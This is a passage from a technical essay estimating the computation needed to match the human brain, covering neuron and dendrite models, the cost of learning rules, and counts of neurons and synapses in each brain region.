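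Two results don't rely on injected current. Gerstner and Naud reported that a simple threshold model predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between eye and cortex, while the animal's retina received visual stimulation. Dong Song and colleagues used recorded incoming spikes to predict the output of hippocampal cells in rats performing a memory task, with about 95% accuracy from one millisecond to the next. That figure may overstate how well the model predicts spikes, because for a neuron that fires once a second, a model that always predicts silence is right in 99.9% of milliseconds.

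A prediction score also doesn't measure which spikes matter. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's experts, gave the example of a model of vision that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Testing networks on tasks comes closer to measuring this. Loyola-Jara, Fernández-Rodríguez and Baladron (2026), in *Evolving spiking neural networks*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design small networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. With two input neurons per measurement, networks of Izhikevich neurons averaged 499.9 out of 500 points, and networks of the simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neurons averaged only 120. With 20 input neurons per measurement, each firing several spikes, the simpler networks rose to 289 and the Izhikevich networks fell to 376. On a second task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the simpler networks did slightly better with two input neurons per measurement. So the Izhikevich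 model's extra 8 operations per update sometimes improve performance, but changing how the signals are fed in can make up part of the difference.

### Computing less often

All these totals assume that a program updates every neuron at every step. Sarpeshkar seems not to have assumed this. As Carlsmith reads him, he counted 1,200 FLOPs, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, only when a neuron fires. At his rate of 5 Hz, 10^11 neurons would then need 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 200 times less than if the model ran continuously. But a program has to follow the voltage between spikes to know when the next one is due. It could do that with a simpler model, but then the detailed one would add little, since spikes are all about the same size.

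Some simulators take longer time steps when little is happening. *NeuroML-DB* reports tests of NEURON, a widely used simulator that can adjust its step to keep the error constant. Each cell model needed a baseline number of steps per simulated second, plus an additional number roughly proportional to its spikes. But these tests used steady injected currents. A neuron in the brain receives spikes so often that a simulator would have few quiet stretches in which to take longer steps.

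A purely event-driven program has no fixed time step, but it has to keep the neurons sorted by when they will next fire. In *SparseProp* (2023), the work per spike therefore grows in proportion to K·log N, where K is the number of synapses per neuron and N is the number of neurons. With K = 2,000 and N = 10^11, the base-2 logarithm is about 37. If each sorting step counts as one operation, a firing rate of 1 Hz requires 10^11 × 2,000 × 37 ≈ 7 × 10^15 operations per second, more than it takes to update every Izhikevich neuron each millisecond. At 0.1 Hz, the total would be about half of what those updates take.

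Christiano's suggestion looks more promising. He told Open Philanthropy that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculate at once which spikes it would have fired in that period. If that took 13 FLOPs per 10-millisecond window, 10^11 neurons would need 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what Izhikevich's model needs and about the same as the synapses need at 0.2 Hz and 3 FLOPs per event. Nobody has shown that 13 would be enough, and a program that only sums the inputs in each window loses the order in which they arrived. Some sensory systems, such as the one barn owls use to locate sounds, depend on spike times to within a millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not in all of them, in which case only some neurons would need to be simulated in 1-millisecond steps.

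## How much could computation in dendrites add?

In point-neuron models, an input has the same effect wherever it arrives on the cell. Real dendrites alter signals on their way to the cell body, and Carlsmith thinks this is probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computation needed for firing decisions. Estimates of how much dendrites increase the required computation range from about 11% to a factor of a million, though newer models have cut the highest estimate by a factor of more than 500.

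### What branches do to their inputs

Current that enters near the tip of a dendrite partly leaks away before it reaches the cell body, so it arrives weaker and more spread out in time. Two inputs on the same branch also affect each other, because the current each one produces depends on the local voltage. Dendrites contain channels that open when the voltage rises, so several inputs that reach one branch at about the same time can set off a spike within the branch. The inputs then have a much larger effect than they would have separately. Voltage-dependent NMDA receptors make these spikes more likely.

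The order of inputs can matter too. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated nine synapses on one branch of a mouse neuron. The peak voltage at the cell body depended on whether the synapses became active from the tip inwards or in the opposite direction. An artificial network with only four hidden units (units between its input and output) predicted that peak with a correlation of 0.99, so a single branch is fairly easy to imitate.

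It is less clear how much any of this contributes to the brain's tasks. Many of the experiments used tissue slices, and some effects may need particular patterns of input. But Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies did. Spikes use a lot of energy, so dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

### The argument for a small increase

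Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that most dendritic computation consists of summing small groups of inputs and applying a non-linear function to each sum, meaning a function whose output is not proportional to its input. If so, the branching shape of dendrites limits how many such functions a neuron can apply.

Carlsmith's example is a neuron with 1,000 inputs. He counts one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear function. A point neuron adds all the inputs and applies one function:

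1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.

Now divide the inputs among ten branches. Each branch adds 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies a final one:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

The total rises by only 11%. Each branch adds 11 FLOPs, ten for its function and one for the extra addition at the cell body.

Adding branches to a dendritic tree increases the neuron's computation, but only up to a limit. Every junction merges at least two signals into one, so combining 1,000 inputs into a single output takes at most 999 junctions. If each junction does one addition and applies one function that takes 10 FLOPs, the neuron needs 999 × 11 = 10,989 FLOPs, about 11 times as many as the point neuron. The limit depends mostly on how many FLOPs the function takes. If the function is a rectifier, which takes one FLOP, the limit falls to a factor of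 two.

This reasoning assumes that signals flow only towards the cell body and that each function is simple. Spikes can also travel back up the dendrites, which complicates the count, though the tree shape still limits which branches can influence each other. Marblestone and several other experts found the argument plausible, while Druckmann did not.

Simple models have had some success in predicting the effects of dendrites. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network, whose first layer represents the dendritic branches, to predict the response of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. The network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a network without the branch layer. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed model with over 90% accuracy by adding the inputs linearly and applying one non-linear function to the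 total. Both teams tested their models against computer simulations rather than living cells, but the results suggest that a few units can reproduce most of what dendrites do.

### Why the factor can still reach hundreds

The 11-fold limit holds only if the program uses one FLOP for every input at every time step. Event-driven accounting counts input FLOPs only when spikes arrive, so inputs need far fewer FLOPs while branches need just as many. At 1 Hz, 1,000 synapses deliver an average of one spike per millisecond, so a point neuron needs 1 + 10 = 11 FLOPs per 1-millisecond step. If the program also computes every branch at every step, ten branches raise this to 121 FLOPs, 100 branches to 1,111, and 1,000 branches to 11,011, which is 1,001 times the point neuron's total.

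Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. How much it changes the estimate for the whole brain depends on the rest of the model. The next table starts with 10^11 Izhikevich neurons, each with 2,000 synapses. Each synapse receives spikes at 1 Hz, and processing each spike takes 3 FLOPs. This comes to 6 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron's synapses, and updating the neuron itself takes another 13.

| Branches per neuron | FLOPs per branch update | Time between updates (ms) | Total (FLOP/s) | Increase |
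|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.9 × 10^15 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 × 10^15 | 2 times |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7 times |
| 100 | 11 | 10 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7 times |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 59 times |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 580 times |

Taking longer time steps looks like a more promising way to save work than updating a branch only when a spike reaches it. In Beniaguev and colleagues' simulations, NMDA currents decay with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, and a current that changes this slowly doesn't need recalculating every millisecond. With 100 branches per neuron, each branch has 20 synapses and receives a spike about every 50 milliseconds, so it is rarely at rest when the next spike arrives. The cell body also needs the branch's output between spikes.

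The number of branches that matter is therefore more important than the 11-fold limit. Several of Carlsmith's experts expected a few branches to be enough. Ten branches would add less to the total than replacing Izhikevich's model with Hodgkin and Huxley's.

### A seven-layer network for one cell

The strongest evidence for a large increase comes from the main experiment in Beniaguev and colleagues' 2021 *Neuron* paper. They used an existing simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. It includes 12 types of ion channel and divides the dendrites into 639 compartments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for 1,278 inputs in all. They fed in random spikes at rates equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses at 1 Hz and 2,000 inhibitory synapses at 4 Hz, and the simulated cell fired about once a second.

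They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes in each millisecond from the recent input. The best match, a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer, explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without.

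An AUC this high still allows many errors because spikes are so rare. Beniaguev and colleagues turned predicted probabilities into spikes with a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. For a cell that fires once a second, that is two false alarms a second, although a spike predicted one millisecond late also counts as a false alarm.

NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty. After the team removed them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of the same size with the receptors present.

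Carlsmith estimated the computation for the seven-layer network, and Beniaguev told him the figure looked about right. The first layer multiplies each of 1,278 inputs at each of 35 time points by 128 weights, or 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond. The other six layers need 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network uses roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOPs per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is

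2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Some of this work is multiplication by zero. The inputs carry at most about 16 spikes per millisecond, so more than 98% of the numbers entering the first layer are zeros. A program that added weights only for actual spikes would need about 72,000 additions in that layer, instead of 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. This would reduce the total for the brain to about 7 × 10^20, nearly all of it for the later layers.

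Scaling by 10^11 neurons also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Each such cell has the equivalent of 10,000 synapses, so 2 × 10^10 of them would account for all of the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses. Scaling by synapses instead of neurons therefore lowers the total fivefold.

Beniaguev and colleagues called the network's size an upper limit on the complexity of the cell's response. They tried only two kinds of network and thought a wider search would probably find smaller ones, so they released their data for others to use.

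### Smaller networks for the same cell

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used those data to fit a model that works more like a neuron. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it must reprocess a window of past input every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps about 20 numbers that decay at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer combines these numbers with the new input and updates them.

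A second version, Branch-ELM, sums neighbouring inputs on each of 45 branches and gives the small network only those 45 sums. It matched the cell slightly better with far fewer adjustable parameters, which suggests that inputs within a branch add almost linearly and that most of the non-linearity comes from how branches combine.

Spieler and colleagues give FLOPs for 500-millisecond samples. Dividing by 500 gives the computation per millisecond, and the last column scales it to 10^11 neurons. The LSTM is a standard artificial network with memory, which they trained for comparison.

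| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOPs per ms | Brain total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 0.9913 | 530,000 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 0.9918 | 111,000 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,100 | 0.9924 | 36,500 | 3.7 × 10^18 |

Three years after the first estimate, a more accurate model needed about 550 times less computation. The original figure of 2 × 10^21 therefore depended much more on the choice of network than on the complexity of the cell.

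Branch-ELM would work with even less computation. It updates a decaying value for each of its 4,500 synaptic weights every millisecond, but all these values decay at the same rate, so one shared filter per branch would give exactly the same result. The other 3,600 or so parameters need about 7,200 FLOPs per millisecond, which brings the brain total to roughly 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Scaling by synapses instead of neurons lowers this to about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the total for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and about 75 times the total without dendrites.

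Even Branch-ELM doesn't fully use the dendrites' tree shape. Its small network connects every branch to every hidden unit, whereas real branches meet only at junctions. A tree-shaped model with 45 branches, at 11 FLOPs per branch, would need about 500 FLOPs per millisecond, though it might predict the cell's behavior less accurately.

Point neurons do much worse on these data. The leaky integrate-and-fire model scored an AUC of 0.912, so it ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly, against less than 1% for Branch-ELM. This is good evidence that a point neuron can't reproduce the cell's spikes to the millisecond. However, the fitted model tended to stay below its firing threshold, so part of the gap may come from the fitting method.

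### Human and rat neurons

All these networks model a rat cell. In July 2026, a Hebrew University group that included Beniaguev, Segev and London published a comparison of human and rat neurons in *PNAS*. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, reports that human pyramidal neurons respond to inputs in significantly more complex ways than rat ones. It attributes this mainly to the larger membrane area and different branching of their dendrites, and to denser, more strongly non-linear NMDA receptors.

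The group measured complexity by how badly a network of fixed size predicts a cell. According to Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the study, they trained the same three-layer network, 128 channels wide, on each of 24 simulated neurons. They then calculated a Functional Complexity Index from its AUC:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

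The denominator equals 2. The index is 0 for a cell that the network predicts with an AUC of 0.999, 0.5 for an AUC of 0.99, and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The pattern does not seem to depend on the network having three layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review that describes the work, compares one human and one rat cell from the upper layers of cortex. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately.

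The index does not convert into FLOP/s. The network is the same size for every cell, so it uses the same number of FLOPs for a human neuron as for a rat one, and only the error differs. The extra computation needed to remove that error depends on the type of network. In Spieler and colleagues' results for the rat cell, doubling the memory units from 10 to 20 improved the AUC of both the ELM neuron and Branch-ELM enough to lower the index by 0.08 to 0.09. This took 94% more FLOPs in the ELM neuron but only 14% more in Branch-ELM.

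The comparison implies that totals based on rat cells are probably too low for human cells at the same accuracy, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Predicting a cell and using one

*The secret to human cognition* (Dolan, 2026), a news article about the study, describes human neurons as having "significantly greater computational power" than those of other mammals. The study measured only how hard the cells are to predict. Carlsmith points out that a system can be hard to predict without having much computational power, as with a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does.

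Researchers think the dendrites and cell body of a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions calculate logarithms, a multiplication and an addition. Reproducing the cell's voltage in detail might take millions of FLOPs per second, but a program that only had to perform the cell's task might need far fewer, because it could do those few calculations directly.

The prediction tests also probably demand more than the brain's tasks do. The simulated cell received random spikes, so the networks had to learn its response to many patterns that might never occur in a living brain or mean anything there. They also had to predict the cell's voltage and the exact millisecond of each spike, but a living neuron has unreliable synapses and wouldn't respond to the same input in exactly the same way twice. A model only has to be accurate enough for the task, though nobody knows how accurate that is. A few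 branch units per neuron would raise the total by a factor of 2 to 7, and this seems a better guide to the computing power sufficient for the brain's tasks than networks fitted to every spike.

A direct test would be to see what a single neuron can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues propose teaching a layer 5 cell to classify handwritten digits, which a seven-layer network can do. Success would be strong evidence for high estimates, but Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical it would work. Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed simulation of such a cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*. They used a learning method designed for the perceptron, which only adds weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. This task therefore can't show whether a neuron's extra complexity is useful.

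Spieler and colleagues found some evidence that complex units could be useful. They trained ELM neurons to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes. A Branch-ELM with 67,000 parameters was right about 80% of the time, while a network of 500 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 51,000 parameters never got above about 10%. The simpler network was hard to train on long recordings, which may explain part of its failure. The ELM neurons also had five times as many memory units as the version that matched the rat cell, and brains probably can't use the training method. Spieler and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about what a single biological neuron can learn. If complex units turn out to be this useful, each one will need more computation, but a machine may need fewer of them.

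## How much does learning add?

All the counts so far keep the synaptic weights fixed. A brain with fixed weights could still tie a shoelace, and it might hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds as a pattern of firing, but it could not learn the violin. Carlsmith points out that acquiring new skills is one of the tasks a brain performs, so an estimate of the computation needed for all of those tasks has to include the computation needed for learning, l.

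Learning involves changes on very different timescales. In short-term plasticity, recent spikes make a synapse stronger or weaker for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, while long-term plasticity lasts longer. Neurons also adjust their own thresholds, resting voltages and ion channels, and when this requires new proteins, a response within minutes is considered fast. New synapses grow and old ones disappear over days or weeks, though De Schutter told Carlsmith that networks can rewire themselves in tens of minutes.

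The computation needed for short-term plasticity is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose each spike uses up a fixed fraction of the neurotransmitter a synapse has ready, and the supply then recovers exponentially. When a spike arrives, a program simulating the synapse calculates how far the supply has recovered, subtracts what the spike releases and scales the synapse's weight accordingly. That takes about 18 FLOPs, 10 of them for the exponential. Looking the exponential up in a table reduces the total to about 8. Carlsmith allows 1 to 10 FLOPs.

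### A rule based on spike timing

Most models of long-term plasticity are Hebbian, which means that a weight changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. A program can implement this with two traces, x for the sender and y for the receiver, which jump at each spike and then decay:

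When the sender fires: w ← w − B·y, then x ← x + 1

When the receiver fires: w ← w + A·x, then y ← y + 1

Here w is the weight, and A and B set the speed of learning. Suppose A is 0.01 and the decay time is 20 milliseconds. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, x has fallen to 0.61, so the weight rises by 0.0061. If it fires 50 milliseconds before, the weight rises by only 0.0008.

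Each weight change takes one multiplication and one addition or subtraction. The weight changes when the sending neuron fires and also when the receiving neuron fires, but the formula for C includes only the sender's firing. If both neurons fire equally often, there are two weight changes per synaptic event, which take 4 FLOPs.

All of a neuron's outgoing synapses can share one x, and all its incoming synapses can share one y, which reduces the computation the traces add. Decaying two traces per neuron every millisecond takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With 2 × 10^14 synapses, that is 1 FLOP per synaptic event at a firing rate of 1 Hz and 5 at 0.2 Hz, so l is between 5 and 9. If synapses differ in their decay times, each needs its own traces. Updating both traces whenever either neuron fires, and then changing the weight, takes about 28 FLOPs, which makes l = 56, or 16 if the exponentials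 are looked up in a table.

Carlsmith estimates that Hebbian rules take 3 to 5 FLOPs per synaptic update, based on a conversation with Eliasmith, who uses such a rule in his simulations. This agrees with the 4 FLOPs counted above if synapses update only when a neuron fires. If every synapse instead updated every millisecond, at five FLOPs per update, the total would be 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Rewards that arrive late

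Many learning rules add a third factor, such as a reward signal. In an example Marblestone gave Open Philanthropy, a synapse strengthens if both neurons were active and dopamine arrives within about three seconds. The synapse's eligibility has to be stored in the meantime, so modellers give it a "flag" variable that rises with spikes and decays over time. Marblestone warned that setting these flags might take a lot of fast computation even if the flags act slowly.

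If a synapse's flag decays exponentially and many synapses receive the same dopamine signal, the program needs to update each synapse only when one of its two neurons fires. It keeps one running total of the dopamine signal for all of them, discounted for the decay. At each spike, it multiplies the synapse's flag by the change in the total since that synapse's last update and adds the result to the synapse's weight. Including the new contribution to the flag, this takes about 6 FLOPs per spike of either neuron, or 12 per synaptic event, plus the computation for the shared traces. This shortcut would not work for a flag that decays in a more complicated way.

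Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues used a rule of this family in the experiments described earlier, which supports counting by events here too.

### Learning by gradient descent

Artificial networks learn by gradient descent. After each attempt, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The usual method, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the network. Carlsmith estimates that a network that learns needs about twice as much computation as one that doesn't, reasoning that the backward and forward passes take roughly equal computation. The figure comes from Blake Richards of McGill University, who discussed the computation needed for learning in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*.

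Standard machine-learning accounting gives a factor of three. For one connection with input a, weight w and error δ:

| Step | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Add w·a to the receiving unit's total | 2 |
| Backward | Add w·δ to the sending unit's error | 2 |
| Weight change | Subtract a·δ from w, with the learning rate already applied to δ | 2 |

The factor of two leaves out one of the last two rows. This omission hardly matters for the brain, because a spike has the value 1, which makes two of the multiplications unnecessary. Carrying the signal forward then takes one FLOP and learning takes three, so l = 3. This assumes one backward pass for each spike. If errors travelled back through every synapse ten times a second while spikes arrived once a second, l would be about 21.

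Researchers disagree about whether brains do anything like this. Marblestone said that in current theories, one part of a neuron's dendrites handles the forward signal and another handles the error, and he did not think this would take much computation. He expected both three-factor rules and backpropagation-like rules to fall within a factor of 10 or 100 of one FLOP per spike. Richards thought it reasonable to allow about ten times as much computation for learning as for transmission.

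Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, would greatly increase the estimate. Storing the curvature for every pair of 2 × 10^14 weights would take 4 × 10^28 numbers. Christiano called it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, and Marblestone had never seen a proposal for how it could. A network can also learn by making random changes and keeping those that bring reward. This takes less computation per attempt than backpropagation but many more attempts, and Richards thought people learn from too little data for it to be the brain's main method.

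### Synapses with hidden variables

In simple models, a synapse that changes easily enough to form new memories soon loses old ones. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model in which each synapse has several variables that influence one another on different timescales, so the fast variables record new experience while the slow ones preserve older memories. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument for a model that requires more computation persuasive in principle, because it starts with a known failure of simple models.

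His estimate is 2 to 30 times the computation of a model with one variable per synapse, and he calls it very uncertain. The upper figure reflects the 30 extra variables per synapse that Christos Kaplanis and colleagues used in 2018, when they tested the idea in artificial networks. But their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the version without the extra variables.

A measured slowdown is a poor guide to FLOPs, because running time also includes work unrelated to synapses, and a processor may do the extra arithmetic while it would otherwise be waiting for data. Counting the operations gives a larger number. If the variables form a chain in which neighbours exchange some of their contents, each link needs a subtraction, a multiplication and two additions. Thirty links therefore need 120 FLOPs per update, slightly more than the 100 that Carlsmith treats as enough to cover such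 models.

But slow variables don't need frequent updates. If each link changes half as fast as the one before it and the program updates it half as often, the whole chain needs fewer than 8 FLOPs per update of the first link. So a synapse with 30 hidden variables could plausibly add 8 to 120 FLOPs per synaptic event.

### Reasons to expect a small addition

Growing new synapses adds almost nothing. Carlsmith cites a study by Zuo and colleagues in which adult mice lost and formed 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses, over two weeks. At 5%, a human brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses would gain about 8 million a second and lose as many. Even if each of these changes took a million FLOPs, they would add only 0.08 to 0.4 FLOPs per synaptic event. De Schutter's faster rewiring hardly changes this result. If every synapse in the brain were replaced every half hour,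 at 100 FLOPs each, l would rise by less than 0.3.

The argument from slow chemistry is weaker. Many reactions inside synapses take seconds, and early experiments on lasting changes used spike trains of 3 to 15 seconds. But if neurons fire at 1 Hz or less, a process that needs updating every second needs it at least as often as spikes arrive. Carlsmith also notes that even when changes are rare, the variables that determine whether they happen can need frequent updates. Spike-timing rules, for example, depend on differences of a few milliseconds.

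In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) guesses that learning matters for fewer than 1% of synaptic events, partly because he thinks the cortex changes only where something surprising happens. If he is right, even a learning rule that takes 100 FLOPs would add less than one FLOP per event on average. However, a program would still need a way to tell which events to ignore without using much compute.

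Carlsmith argues from energy use, starting with Lennie's budget for the cortex. He adds up 28% for neurons' resting voltages, 13% for pumping ions back after spikes and 13% for the spikes themselves, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Very naively, he says, learning should then less than double the computation. The two 13% items look like the same energy counted twice, since pumping accounts for nearly all of a spike's energy use in Lennie's calculation. Counted once, they bring signalling to 41%. The resting voltages of glia take another 10%, leaving 49%. That is more than signalling uses, so the limit would be slightly more than double.

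The bigger problem is that chemical changes can use very little energy. Many of the reactions that alter a synapse attach a phosphate group to a protein, which takes one ATP molecule. A synaptic event uses about 80,000 ATP molecules, so a thousand such reactions per event would raise its energy use by little more than 1%, but a model that followed each reaction would need thousands of FLOPs per event.

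### Ion channels and davidad's thousand

Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so learning could require a very large amount of computation if each channel were tuned separately. But a cell presumably adjusts how many channels of each type a stretch of membrane contains. The detailed rat cell that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated has 12 channel types and 639 compartments, which gives at most about 7,700 channel densities to adjust, compared with the equivalent of 10,000 synapses. Tuning the densities as well as the synapses would therefore less than double the number of adjustable quantities. If the densities changed no more than once a second, the added computation would be similar to that of a synaptic learning rule at 1 Hz.

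David Dalrymple (davidad), another expert Carlsmith consulted, gives a much higher estimate. In an exchange on X, he and his opponent agreed that the brain has 10^14 synapses but disagreed about how much computation each one needs. The opponent estimated about 1 FLOP per synapse per second and davidad about 1,000, which gives 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The opponent copied davidad's reply into a comment under Byrnes's post, which preserves the exchange.

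In that reply, davidad said his estimate would be much lower without learning and memory, so the dispute is mostly about l. He argued that spike-timing plasticity has complex dynamics on a scale of about 10 milliseconds, and that networks of reactions inside the cell may tune other properties besides synaptic weights. Such processes could matter for learning even if they are too slow to affect the brain's immediate response, which is a common reason for dismissing them. He guessed that each compartment contains about ten interacting variables that evolve at about 100 Hz "in importantly nonlinear ways", which gives about 1,000 updates per second per compartment.

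Davidad's figure assumes that each update takes one FLOP and that the variables need updating all the time. He didn't defend either choice in detail. One FLOP is very little for variables that interact. If each depended on all ten, even a linear model would need about 200 FLOPs per step, or 20,000 a second. But if the variables settled within 100 milliseconds of a spike, ten steps of ten updates would be enough, and l would be about 100, the top of Carlsmith's range. Constant updating is necessary only if the variables change nonlinearly, because a program can calculate linear changes over a long interval in one step, as it does with decaying traces. Davidad offered no measurements to show that the nonlinear part matters for what a person can learn.

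Carlsmith thinks the most obvious way to get much higher totals is to count by time steps instead of spikes. Some of the experts he consulted seemed to routinely multiply variables by time steps.

### Choosing a value

The table applies each rule to 2 × 10^14 synapses. The two spike-timing rows include the computation for the shared traces, and the row for hidden variables assumes that the program updates all thirty at every synaptic event.

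| Rule | l at 0.2 Hz | l at 1 Hz | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, one backward pass per spike | 3 | 3 | 1.2–6 × 10^14 |
| Spike timing, shared traces | 9 | 5 | 3.6 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Spike timing with reward flags | 17 | 13 | 6.8 × 10^14 to 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Thirty hidden variables | 120 | 120 | 4.8 × 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16 |
| Davidad's 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^17 |

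Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, a range that several of his experts found reasonable and that includes Sarpeshkar's 10. He counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method, but he doesn't think ignorance about how the brain learns is by itself a reason to expect a high number. A value of about 10 fits the simpler learning rules. Assuming 3 FLOPs per event for transmission and Izhikevich's model for the neurons, adding 10 for learning raises the brain's total from 1.4 × 10^15 to 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 0.2 Hz, and from 1.9 × 10^15 to 3.9 × 10^15 at 1 Hz. Davidad's figure would raise either total more than a hundredfold.

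Learning may also account for part of the computation outside l. Marblestone suggested to Open Philanthropy that the brain might have so many neurons and synapses because they help it find solutions while it learns. Once it has found a solution, a much smaller network might do the same job. If so, a machine that only used skills already learned could work with far fewer than S synapses and no learning rule.

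## Which parts of the brain have to be counted?

The totals so far are based on a brain of 10^11 similar neurons that share 2 × 10^14 synapses, but most of the neurons are in the cerebellum and most of the synapses are in the cerebral cortex. Someone who thinks only the cortex matters for thought can therefore drop four fifths of the neurons from the estimate, but only about a tenth of the synapses.

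### Where the neurons and synapses are

Azevedo and colleagues counted 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum (*Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse*) and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex (*The uniqueness of the human brain*). The rest of the brain has about a billion. *All brains are made of this* defines the rest of the brain as the brainstem, the striatum and the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

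Counts from sampled slices of tissue are higher. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives averages of 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. It gives 109 billion for the cerebellum, from a study of 19 men. By either method, the cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex.

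Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells. Each receives only four or five inputs from mossy fibres, which bring in signals from elsewhere, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*. With four inputs each, 69 billion granule cells have 2.8 × 10^11 incoming synapses, less than 0.2% of the number in the cortex.

The granule cells send signals to Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. There are few Purkinje cells, but each has a very large number of inputs. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, reconstructed five human Purkinje cells and found 6 to 7 centimetres of dendrite in each. From the density of spines, they estimated that each cell has 400,000 to 600,000 spines. Some spines have several swellings that might each be a separate contact, so they suggest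 that a cell could receive up to a million inputs.

*The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (Masoli, Rizza and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 360,000 spines and notes that nobody knows whether each swelling has a working synapse. The number could be much lower still, because *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells* reports only 2 spines per micrometre of dendrite, less than a third of Busch and Hansel's density.

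Estimates of the number of Purkinje cells also differ, from 15 million in *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* to 28 million in Walløe and colleagues' review. At 360,000 synapses per cell, 28 million Purkinje cells have about 10^13 synapses. Even at a million per cell, they would have 2.8 × 10^13, less than a fifth of the cortex's total. Synapses on other cell types would add to the cerebellum's count.

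| Region | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 6.9 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Everything else | 10^9 | 10^13 |
| Whole brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^14 |

The figure for cortical synapses lies between two direct counts, one by Pakkenberg's group in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) and one by Tang's group. The last 10^13 synapses are a guess, based on 10,000 synapses for each remaining neuron, which is the top of the textbook range. The total is at the bottom of the range that AI Impacts got by extrapolating from the neocortex to the whole brain.

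### How much a smaller brain saves

The next table applies the formula to the whole brain, to the cortex with the thalamus, and to the cortex alone. The thalamus is only part of the "everything else" row, but the table counts the entire row as thalamus, which gives an upper limit for the thalamus. The table uses the same firing rate everywhere. The second column is c + l, the FLOPs per synaptic event, and the first row leaves out learning.

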